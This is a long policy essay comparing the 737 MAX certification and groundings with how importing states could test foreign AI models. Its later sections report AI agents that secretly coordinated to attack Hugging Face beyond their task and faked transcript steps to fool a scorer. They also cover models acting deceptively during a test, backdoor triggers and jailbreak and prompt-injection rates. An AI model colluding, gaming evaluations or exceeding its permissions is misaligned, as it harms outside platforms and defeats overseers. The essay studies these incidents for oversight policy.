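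Some of this overlaps with Velland's concerns. A test for false medical information would be useful if the ministry could see the questions and results, though they would be in Chinese. But a model can also pass by refusing to discuss subjects that people in Velland are free to discuss. The guidance told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

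The filing also covers a service in China, which may differ from what another country imports. Suppose a Chinese company files a chatbot that filters questions and answers, then releases the weights of the model behind it. Velland downloads the model without the filters, and an aviation authority would regard this version as a different design. The Chinese rules do not apply to models that nobody offers to the mainland public, so the regulator may never have assessed the model in the form that Velland uses.

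Chinese researchers do test for more extreme dangers. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also released test results covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. Importing states can use this work as evidence. But a developer can complete the filing without such tests, and a bad result does not stop a release.

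### Whether informal testing could still be good

Defenders of the American approach can accept all this and still argue that its tests are among the best anywhere. An NSA specialist can find cyber weaknesses just as well in a model that the developer volunteered. The FAA had a legal veto over the MAX and still missed a fatal fault, so a formal certificate does not prove the work was good. An informal relationship might even make AI engineers more open, because the tester cannot fine their company. Boeing's procedures discouraged its employees from speaking freely to the FAA.

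There is some evidence that testing in a model's home country also protects users elsewhere. In 2025, CAISI's testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They found two weaknesses that would have let an attacker take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. Their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The fix made users safer everywhere, including in countries whose officials didn't know about the tests.

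This gives importing states a good reason to want more American testing, even if they can never read the results, but less reason to rely on it. If Velland's ministry knows only that some Americans may have looked at a model for up to 30 days, it cannot tell whether they found nothing, found a problem that the developer fixed, or found one that the developer decided to accept.

Voluntary testing handles the third possibility worst. OpenAI had good reason to fix a bug that it could remove in a day. If a repair would take six months while competitors released models, the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the finding instead, and CAISI could not overrule it. Khan also questions whether the government can apply its special expertise to AI models, because the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't yet exist in usable form.

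### What would show that a home regulator is reliable

The most persuasive evidence would be a record of decisions that went against a domestic developer's interests. Suppose a strict regulator would require changes to 30% of new models before release, and a lax one would require changes to 5%. The chance that the next ten models would all be released unchanged is about 3% under the strict regulator (0.7¹⁰) and about 60% under the lax one (0.95¹⁰). If that happened, an importing state that had thought the two equally likely should be about 95% confident that the regulator is lax. It would need to allow for the chance that developers had become more careful, and it could not make this calculation if the regulator kept its demands secret.

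A regulator could publish a record of its assessment without revealing anything dangerous. For example, it could say that it tested a model for biological misuse and required two changes, that the developer made one of them, and why it accepted the model without the other.

They should also ask who did the work. For the MAX, it would have been useful to know that 24 engineers were supervising five programmes and that the FAA had delegated the safety documents on MCAS. For an AI model, the regulator could state how many of its own people tested it, for how long and with what access, and which conclusions it took from the developer. If the developer changed the model after the tests, the regulator should say whether anyone checked it again. Boeing made a late change of this kind when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

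Foreign review would reveal more than any of these disclosures. With access to Boeing's documents, nine outside authorities found serious weaknesses in the FAA's work on the MAX in only four weeks of meetings. CAISI could open its files to a few foreign institutes in the same way, under secrecy rules if necessary. The FAA invited reviewers only after the second crash, but an AI regulator that wanted other countries to rely on it could invite them now.

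## What importing aviation authorities did after the 737 MAX crashes

EASA had its own chance to find the fault in MCAS. In June 2012 Boeing applied to both the FAA and EASA for approval of the 737 MAX, and both granted it in March 2017, so European engineers had almost five years to examine the aircraft. A second review by a strong importing authority should have helped in this case if such reviews help at all.

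### What EASA examined before the crashes

EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains how the agency chose what to examine in its original review. Its engineers concentrated on new features that the American side had highlighted, new problems in showing compliance, and differences between European and American rules. They looked closely at the new engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift). MCAS got no such attention because nobody had adequately presented it to EASA as novel or critical. When EASA returned to MCAS after the crashes, it had to start from basic principles.

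EASA also missed two faults that its dependence on what others highlighted does not explain. Its original team looked at how crews would handle unreliable airspeed readings and at how Boeing had applied the wiring rules. After the crashes, EASA concluded that the airspeed procedure gave pilots too much to do and that some of the wiring broke the rules. So a limited review can miss a fault even in a subject it covers. This is harder for supporters of national review to answer than EASA's failure over MCAS, because better information from Boeing would not obviously have helped.

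EASA also followed the FAA after the first crash, adopting its emergency order to crews on 7 November 2018, the day the FAA issued it. European airlines got the warning quickly, but they kept flying the MAX, relying on the FAA's judgement that pilots could handle the fault.

### Who grounded the aircraft, and when

The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019. The main authorities then acted in this order:

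- **11 March:** China told its airlines to stop flying the MAX. They had 97 of them, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Boeing 737 Max With Airworthiness Directive*.
- **12 March:** Singapore restricted flights, and EASA banned the MAX from European skies, including flights by foreign airlines.
- **13 March:** Canada, India and the United States grounded it.

On 11 March, the FAA was still telling other authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. It received satellite tracking data that day and, by its own account, analysed it until the early hours of 13 March, the day it grounded the aircraft. EASA had acted on 12 March because the technical evidence already suggested that the two crashes had similar causes.

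The authorities mostly disagreed about how much evidence they needed before grounding the aircraft. Grounding it unnecessarily would cost airlines money and strand passengers, but waiting too long could kill another planeload of people. A regulator can weigh those risks without understanding the software, so importing states could act before the FAA, which knew the aircraft best. The FAA also had an American manufacturer to consider, though neither agency's account shows that concern for Boeing held it back.

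### EASA's second review

EASA told the FAA on 1 April 2019 what it intended to examine. In September its director, Patrick Ky, described four conditions to the European Parliament, which AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reported:

1. EASA would approve all of Boeing's design changes itself and delegate none of that work to the FAA.
2. EASA would review the aircraft's other safety-critical systems, which the agreement with the United States had left to the FAA.
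3. EASA would need a complete understanding of both accidents.
4. Pilots would need adequate training.

Ky admitted that the second condition was "not very popular with our American colleagues". It reopened work that Europe had already agreed to accept.

About 20 experts worked on the review for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). If they had all worked on it full time, that would be about 33 person-years. By September 2019, they had gone through more than 500 documents and actions and were meeting Boeing online two or three times a week. They had also asked for 70 test points in the simulator and in flight, including false sensor readings and the loss of MCAS.

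Even this review was selective. Ky told the parliament that it was "simply impossible" for a staff of 800 to dissect every software analysis that manufacturers such as Airbus produced, so EASA wanted to see only what was critical to safety. As MCAS had shown, the hard part is identifying what is critical.

EASA began by asking why the aircraft needed MCAS. Its flight tests confirmed that the MAX needed MCAS to meet the handling rules near a stall, but that the aircraft stayed stable and could land safely without it. This mattered because the new software switches MCAS off when the two sensors disagree. If the aircraft had been dangerous without MCAS, Boeing's repair would have created a new hazard.

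The engineers then looked for anything else that could push the nose down by mistake. They audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer, to check that both followed proper development processes. They also read the resulting safety analyses, and European pilots flew the critical failure scenarios.

Some of the most useful evidence came when EASA's pilots used a simulator to test failures that Boeing had already analysed on paper. They got results that differed from what Boeing had documented as expected. None of these differences amounted to an unsafe condition, but a reviewer who only read the documents would not have known about them.

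EASA also reviewed Boeing's hazard assessments for six systems. It again found nothing immediately unsafe, but it doubted that Boeing had followed accepted practice and concluded that the methodological problems behind MCAS "were not an isolated case". Boeing agreed to revise several old safety analyses and to change its process for future versions of the 737.

### Which findings were EASA's own

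EASA should not be credited with finding every fault that its report describes. For example, some of the wires that carried commands and power to the stabiliser ran too close together, so damage to one bundle could have moved the stabiliser without any command from the pilots and caused the same kind of dive as MCAS. EASA reported that its review identified this risk. According to the FAA, however, the FAA had asked for a wider evaluation, Boeing determined that the wiring broke the rules, and the FAA then evaluated Boeing's conclusion.

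Both accounts could be true, since the agencies and Boeing were working together, so the wiring is weak evidence that Europe found something the Americans would have missed. The fix went into every country's aircraft, which is good evidence that a wider review after an accident is worthwhile.

EASA has a stronger claim to credit for its ban on certain precision approaches. In these approaches, the aircraft uses its own navigation equipment to follow a narrow path to the runway, and a small error in height or position can matter a great deal. Boeing had not suitably tested what would happen if a sensor failed during the approach. EASA tried several such failures in a simulator, decided that the results did not fully meet its safety objective, and prohibited the approaches for what it expected to be a short time.

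The change to the pilot-recognition time also came from EASA. Pilots must switch off the autopilot above a certain height so that they have room to recover if it fails. Boeing had calculated that height by assuming pilots would notice a failure within half a second. EASA thought Boeing had too little evidence for this and used one second instead. An aircraft with a faulty autopilot loses more height in the longer time, so pilots have to take over sooner.

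EASA and Canada both worked on a way for pilots to stop a false stick-shaker warning. The stick shaker warns of a stall by loudly vibrating the control column. A false sensor reading can set it off and keep it going, as happened throughout the Lion Air aircraft's second-last flight. EASA confirmed in simulator sessions that crews had too much to do in this situation, so its new procedure lets them stop the shaking by pulling a circuit breaker. Canada's test pilots evaluated a similar procedure, and Canada also required coloured caps on the breakers so pilots could find them.

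These differences all concern how people fly the aircraft. EASA required the same software and wiring changes as the FAA. It also got Boeing to agree to one larger improvement, a better way of handling false readings from the angle sensors, which Boeing would build into the later 737-10 and then add to aircraft already in service. This improvement may turn out to matter more than the restrictions in the manual, but EASA did not consider it necessary before the MAX could fly again.

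EASA made its own decisions about the MAX and called its assessment "entirely independent", but much of its evidence came from Boeing, as it did for the other authorities. EASA's pilots did much of their testing in Boeing's engineering simulator. When the pandemic limited their access to it, EASA had to rely partly on other authorities' tests to assess one kind of failure, and finish its own work after the MAX was back in service. An error in the simulator could have misled every agency that used it, although flight tests gave EASA some protection.

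### Different dates for the same aircraft

The United States cleared the MAX first, and the FAA sent foreign regulators its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) the same day. The FAA had already said it would strongly recommend its corrections to every country where the MAX was registered. Other governments accepted nearly all of the corrections, but some took much longer than others.

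| Authority | Decision | Added to the American conditions | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | – | A long account of the faults, corrections and tests |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 | Nothing | A short notice that its own staff agreed with the FAA |
| Canada | 18 January 2021; flights allowed from the end of 20 January | Stick-shaker procedure, coloured breaker caps, extra training | Answers to public questions about each difference |
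| Europe | 27 January 2021 | Stick-shaker procedure, ban on some precision approaches, longer recognition time | A 20-page technical report |
| India | 26 August 2021 | Local requirements for return to service | Figures on flights in other countries |
| China | 2 December 2021, for the design changes only | One measure that Europe and Canada also required; further conditions before flights | A finding that the changes were adequate |

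Brazil assigned about twenty engineers and pilots to its review, roughly as many as Europe, and then adopted the American directive unchanged. ANAC (2020), the Brazilian regulator, says the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities had discussed the requirements together before the FAA settled them, so anything the Brazilians contributed at that stage would appear in the American directive. Comparing the authorities' final requirements therefore understates what foreign reviewers added, but outsiders have to take each authority's word for its influence.

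Canada makes the largest claim of this kind. Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements* (2021) says the department spent more than 15,000 hours on its review and helped shape many of the FAA's decisions. That is about a quarter of the time the FAA had spent by August 2020. The department also said its extra measures did not mean an American-configured MAX was "inherently unsafe", and it let foreign airlines fly their MAXs into Canada. Europe was stricter and asked foreign airlines to meet requirements equivalent to its own.

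Canada's position suggests that the extra measures improved an aircraft that was already acceptable. They may still have mattered, since a crew dealing with a false stall warning is already busy. But no evidence shows that the MAX has been less safe in Brazil, which did not adopt them.

EASA opened its reasoning to the most outside criticism. It published a draft of its decision on 24 November 2020 and gave the public 28 days to comment. It received 38 comments, and Ky said none justified a major change, according to Aviation Today. EASA then published its technical report alongside the final decision, partly to show national authorities how its review had differed from the FAA's.

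India waited for evidence from flights. *Indian Regulatory Body Lifts Boeing 737 MAX Ban* quotes the regulator's count that 17 regulators had approved the aircraft and 34 airlines had made 122,824 departures since December 2020 with "no untoward reporting". Crashes are so rare that this record is only limited evidence of safety. If the repaired aircraft had crashed on average once in every 41,000 flights, at least sixty times the worldwide rate, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing no crash in that many departures. The lack of reports of lesser trouble is more reassuring, because sensor faults and false warnings should occur much more often than crashes. Even so, India depended mainly on engineering that other authorities had reviewed.

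### Why China took longer

China grounded the MAX first and was the last major market to clear it. Aviation Today's *China Issues Airworthiness Directive for Boeing 737 MAX System and Manual Changes* (2021) describes the changes China required in its December 2021 directive as identical to the American ones. Chen and Broderick's *China Green-Lights Boeing 737 MAX Modifications* is slightly more exact, reporting that China required essentially the American measures plus one that Europe and Canada had also required.

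The directive approved the repairs but kept the ban. Yicai Global reported that lifting it also required pilots to complete their retraining and the accident investigations to reach clear conclusions. A senior Chinese official expected flights to resume around the end of the year, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

China asked for almost the same repairs, so a disagreement about the design cannot explain its delay in clearing the aircraft. Part of the delay may have been technical, because the Ethiopian investigation was still open when Europe cleared the aircraft. Politics may also have played a part, since relations between China and the United States were poor and Boeing wanted access to a very large market. The official record supports the technical explanation and doesn't rule out the political one.

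### States that followed another authority

Most countries did not conduct a review like Europe's. Australia cleared the MAX on 26 February 2021, when its airworthiness engineers decided the FAA's requirements needed no additions. No Australian airline was flying the type, according to ch-aviation's *Australia ungrounds the B737 MAX* (2021), so an Australian review would have cost a lot and protected few people.

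New Zealand announced its decision on the same day. It had no MAX on its register and expected only one airline, Fiji Airways, to fly the aircraft into the country. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2021) relied on the American, Canadian and European directives and agreed its position with Australia and Singapore. It gave no blanket approval and said it would check that each airline had completed the required work.

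This was a sensible way for a small authority to use its time, but New Zealand could do it only because Canada and Europe had done their own reviews. Without those reviews, it would have had to rely on the regulator that approved the faulty design to judge whether the repair was safe.

Singapore had more at stake because Singapore Airlines owned the aircraft. The country had joined Australia and New Zealand in endorsing the three foreign directives, but its regulator, CAAS, kept its restrictions until 6 September 2021 (CAAS, 2021). By then it could examine nine months of flights by other countries' airlines. CAAS adopted the American directive and added simulator sessions on managing workload in an emergency, which it could require without repeating the review of the flight control software.

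### Whether Europe kept its promise

Ky told the European Parliament in January 2021 that EASA had been reducing its involvement in American projects and would now increase it. "We have stopped this trend," he said, according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*. EASA would make more of its own safety assessments of American, Canadian and Brazilian designs, and would bring in specialists on pilot behaviour earlier, while manufacturers could still change the design cheaply.

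The trend has since resumed in places. The lighter process that EASA and the FAA adopted for low-risk aircraft in October 2024 is consistent with Ky's promise, because it was meant to free engineers for riskier designs. The four authorities' wider plan is harder to reconcile with that promise. Transport Canada's *Joint Sectorial Committee on Certification Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap* describes a 2025 to 2030 strategy in which each would accept the others' work with "limited or no technical involvement".

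The strategy does make this depend on building confidence and judging the risk of each project. An authority could follow it and still closely examine the next system like MCAS, if somebody recognised the risk. But agencies with limited staff always have a reason to check less, and the memory of an accident fades. In June 2026, the heads of the FAA and EASA renewed their commitment to cooperate and share information, which EASA (2026) presented as a response to rapid innovation.

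### The C919

Europe has been much slower to accept the C919, an airliner from China's Comac that competes with the Airbus A320 and the 737. In April 2025, EASA's new director, Florian Guillermet, said certification would take another three to six years. Formal work had begun about four years earlier, but only two of those years had been fully productive, according to Aviacionaldia's *Comac C919 will need three to six years for European certification* (2025). The whole process would therefore take seven to ten years, compared with the usual five to eight.

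Guillermet gave technical reasons. He said EASA still had to test parts of the design and fly the aircraft, but he had no doubt that Comac would succeed. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, later cited sources who said in July that the European pilots were finishing their test flights, although nobody could say when approval would follow.

A European agency that delays a rival to Airbus will attract suspicion, but it also faces pressure to approve the rival quickly. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported that Europe's slowness in approving the C919 was said to be the reason for delays to Airbus deliveries in China.

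One way to tell a technical dispute from a political one is to ask what the manufacturer could do to end it. Comac can supply the data and complete the tests that EASA requires. Airbus could not end a delay of the kind NBR describes by changing its aircraft, because the complaint is about another company's certificate. This method is imperfect, since a regulator with political motives can always ask for another test flight, but outsiders can at least check, for example, whether EASA keeps adding requirements after Comac has met the old ones.

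### The Gulfstream dispute

The clearest case of political pressure came from the exporting country. In January 2026, President Trump accused Canada of refusing to certify business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. He threatened to put a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft and withdraw their American certification, naming Gulfstream's Canadian rival Bombardier.

Canada certified two of the jets, the G500 and G600, on 15 February and two newer ones, the G700 and G800, on 23 February. The newer pair raised a technical question because the FAA had approved them in 2024 on condition that Gulfstream later prove they worked properly when ice could form in the fuel system. Newsday (2026) reported that Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove this, so Canada certified the jets before the deadline.

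Canadian ministers denied giving in. One said before the approvals that certification was already well under way and "something we don't politicize", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Says Jet Approval Trump Complained About Is Underway* (2026). The transport minister later pointed out that Gulfstream had already submitted its applications. The approvals also have a reasonable technical defence, since Canada accepted a risk that the FAA had already accepted for more than a year.

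Still, Reuters' *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat* (2026) noted that some of the approvals had been delayed for years, and all four then arrived within about a month of the threats. The pressure very probably affected the timing, but the dates don't show whether it changed anybody's judgement about safety. That would be easier to determine if Canada had explained these approvals as fully as it explained its decision on the MAX, but the news came out through an entry in a government database.

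The threat against Bombardier fails the test that the C919 case passes, because no engineering change could have removed the threat. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told Newsday that withdrawing certification for trade reasons would be unprecedented. It would also undermine the certification system, because airlines could no longer assume that an aircraft that lost its certificate was dangerous.

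### What carries over to AI

The findings about pilots offer the strongest parallel with AI. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would notice a failing autopilot in half a second, and EASA asked for the evidence. An AI developer might similarly assume that a nurse will catch a wrong dose before it reaches the patient. Velland could test that assumption by planting errors, like those it might use to check its testers, in practice calls on a busy night.

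Velland's officials will repeat EASA's mistake in the original validation if they examine only the features that the developer describes as new. They should ask for a list of everything that has changed since the last version, including changes the developer considers minor, and pick for themselves some items to test. Even that would not guarantee success, as the wiring showed.

But EASA's second review is a poor guide to whether an importing state could find an unknown danger in a new model, because by April 2019 engineers knew from two crashes where to start. EASA's first review was the only test of what it could find without that help, and it missed MCAS. Those who favour relying on the home regulator can fairly say that no importing authority is known to have stopped the MAX before it killed anyone. Supporters of independent review can reply that EASA was deliberately leaving most of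 the work to the FAA at the time, so nobody had tried independent review.

Twenty months is tolerable for an aircraft that will fly for decades, but it is longer than an AI model stays at the frontier. An AI tester would therefore have to prepare most of the questions, simulated calls and grading rules in advance and reuse them on each new version.

The groundings are easier to copy. China and Europe suspended the MAX on incomplete evidence, before anyone knew exactly what was wrong with it. If two hospitals abroad reported that the same model had given patients fatal advice, Velland could take it off the advice line that afternoon, provided officials had already decided who could give the order and what the nurses would use instead.

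## What outside testers of AI models can and cannot find

EASA could read Boeing's safety analyses, audit its supplier and fly the aircraft before accepting the repaired MAX. A foreign tester of an AI model usually gets much less access. Supporters of national assessment say a skilled team can still learn a lot, while those who would rely on the developer's home regulator say the company never shares the most important evidence. Each side is right about some safety claims, depending on what the developer lets the tester see.

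Hurel and colleagues place grey-box access between black-box access and full inspection. It reveals a few internal signals, such as the scores a model gives to possible next words. But on this scale, the public product and the same model without its safeguards both count as black boxes, and a tester checking whether the model can break into a network may get opposite answers from the two.

### The public product

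Anyone with a subscription can test the public product, and according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment still relies on public products and public information. Subscribers can measure how the model behaves for ordinary users, such as how often it confuses two Vellish medicines. They can also try to get around its safeguards, and a single success is enough to show that it can be done.

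Velland could also check some of the developer's figures. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Velland's testers could write similar requests and count the refusals. If Astra refused only 60%, they would have good reason to ask OpenAI why, but they would need OpenAI's requests to find out whether their own were harder to refuse.

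Even an accurate success rate for single attempts can mislead. If 8.5% of attempts succeed and each is independent of the others, a user who makes ten attempts has about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may notice someone who keeps trying, but a tester who tries each trick only once will still underestimate what a patient criminal could get.

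OpenAI also makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk. If a tester repeatedly asks for hacking tools, OpenAI might soon put their account in that category, and the tester would then be measuring stricter safeguards than a new user would encounter.

If the public version of a model refuses to attack a network, an outside tester cannot tell whether the model is capable of doing it. This matters because safeguards sometimes fail, and someone who stole the model could remove them.

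### A version without safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests versions of models with some safeguards switched off. AISI says it does this to measure the most a model can do. Many of its cyber tests use "ranges", simulated computer networks that the model has to take over without human help.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not available to the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a large improvement on multi-step attacks. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company with a planted way in. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

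AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Range | Model | Networks taken over | Median time and cost |
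|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 attempts | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that when AISI set up the Zero Energy network, it gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login details, but they started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The results therefore support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network from a foothold inside it, but do not establish that it could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next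 version.

The range also had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so nobody knows whether a real company would have caught the model. It had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the model fewer ways in but less to search.

AISI disclosed the mistake, which had made the models look stronger. A mistake that made them look weaker would be harder to notice. If a misconfigured firewall had blocked every route, every run would have failed, and the testers might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

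*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI, offers some confirmation of AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular used different methods, including a test suite in which models try to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, a limit that AISI's range was too easy to reveal. But both models did better on the hard challenges than the medium ones, so the ratings are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI model.

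AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest rating for cyber risk, so an outside tester has confirmed a developer's claim that its models are dangerous. Velland would care more about OpenAI's claim that its safeguards keep the models' cyber abilities away from criminals, which AISI could not check because it tested with the safeguards off. The version it tested in November also predated the public release, for which OpenAI tightened the safeguards. To judge the safeguards, a tester needs a version without them, to learn what the model can do, and the released version, to see how much of that a determined user can still get.

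Tests without safeguards can also harm outsiders. AISI reported that models behaved deceptively and took unapproved actions on an outside platform during one of its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI described another case, in which a configuration error gave models internet access that Irregular had meant to block. AISI blocked internet access throughout the Zero Energy test. Velland would need to be able to reliably contain a model before asking for a version without safeguards.

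### Reasoning traces and fine-tuning

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes for itself while it works on a problem. A model's actions alone may not show why it took them, so testers can use traces to check claims about its reasons.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to such traces when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. During a cyber evaluation, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found traces in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Without the traces, OpenAI could have argued that the agents had misunderstood their instructions. The traces also suggest that the agents were trying mainly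 to learn how the evaluation would score them, and less to steal the answers.

Reasoning traces are good evidence only if the model has not learned to write reassuring ones. OpenAI's agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. METR was unsure why, but suggested it might be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their traces. If another developer rewarded its models for harmless-looking traces, an outside tester might read thousands of them and learn very little. The tester therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, which the traces don't show.

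Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a set of examples. A developer can let testers do this on its own computers without giving them a copy of the model. The testers can then find out how easily somebody could train away the model's refusals, and whether it has abilities that ordinary questions did not reveal.

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of hard biology questions correctly. Velland's testers train it on 200 worked answers and then give it new questions of the same kind, and it scores 75%. Two hundred examples are probably too few to teach a model that much biology, so it must have known most of it already. If the score stays at 30%, the knowledge is more likely to be missing, though a different set of examples might still have raised the score.

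### The weights

A tester who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can switch off the safeguards, repeat a test on exactly the same version a year later, and examine the model's internal computations as it runs. Countries that import models can already do this with open-weight models. Developers of closed models almost never give outsiders a copy of the weights.

The American testing centre needed no help from DeepSeek for its 2025 comparison of Chinese and American models, because DeepSeek had published the weights. The centre tested how the models handled malicious requests from users, and whether agents built on them would follow malicious instructions planted to distract them from their task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about twelve times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the American models.

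Other countries can check the centre's results themselves, since testers in Brazil or Velland can run the same tests on the same open-weight models and compare the numbers. They could not do this with AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI gave them the same version. Open weights therefore let an importing state check the findings of the home regulator and other foreign testers, as well as test the model itself.

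Even testers who have a model's weights can't learn everything about its behaviour. Hurel and colleagues note that the American centre's mandate includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' models, meaning hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Testers with the weights can search more efficiently by looking for unusual activity inside the model, but no method guarantees they will find a trigger.

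Velland could download a model's weights and run the model for a year without learning what data the developer trained it on, or whether the developer had seen a dangerous result in its own tests and published the model anyway.

### The developer's records

METR also needed OpenAI's records of what roughly 1,200 agents had done over several days in July, because no new test could have recovered this information. Most of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release and had since shut down, so METR could not even query it.

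Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that by working together the agents had achieved things none could have achieved alone.

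The first set of transcripts might have been unrepresentative. OpenAI had chosen about 285 of them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set could have missed agents that used the message board for other purposes. After METR raised this in its drafts, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. An importing state that receives evidence from a developer should likewise ask how it was selected.

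OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. These limits excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to prevent another attack. METR's work is strong evidence that the agents knowingly broke the rules, but it does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, which is probably what other governments most want to know.

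OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits that some of its editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, but an accident investigator with a legal right to the records would not have this concern, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

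Even with the records, the investigators could not read everything. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

Records can also support broader claims about a company. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable models and to internal information, according to PulseAugur's *METR*. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have begun operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood serious security measures. A tester with only the public products could not have judged this, because it depended on the companies' internal agents and security.

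### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy showed AISI that the model was capable of it, but GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures showed only that Sol had not managed it under those conditions. Thesis9 notes that AISI accepts Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger text allowance or different prompts. Testers call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and several 2026 results suggest that they can easily do too little of it.

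Time limits alone can reverse a result. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of the model's eleven successful runs would have counted as failures. With a ten-hour limit, a tester might have reported that GPT-6 Astra could not take over the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra would also have failed at least half its runs.

Testers can also miss a capability if they make too few attempts. If Mythos had a 30% chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt, a tester who stopped after three would have about a one-in-three chance (0.7³) of seeing no successes.

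Some tests contain tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym, a benchmark given to OpenAI's agents, asks them to attack programs through particular weaknesses. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. A model with every skill the test was meant to measure would therefore score only about 60 to 70%, and a reader who didn't know this might mistake the gap below 100% for a safety margin.

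Testers may also underestimate what models can do in groups. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased model, so this doesn't show that Sol could have carried out the attack alone. But a country that cleared Sol because it had failed alone on a range would have missed what Sol could contribute to a group.

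Testers also can't infer much about the next model from a clean result. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened this to 4.7 months. Capabilities would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. The next models exceeded even the faster forecast. AISI had expected the Zero Energy test to remain unsolved for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used.

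### When a model recognises the test

Better elicitation will not help much if the model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's agents clearly detected the test. They wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers, and they worked hard to fool it. METR found faked steps in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. This faking was all small in scale and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more skilful faking.

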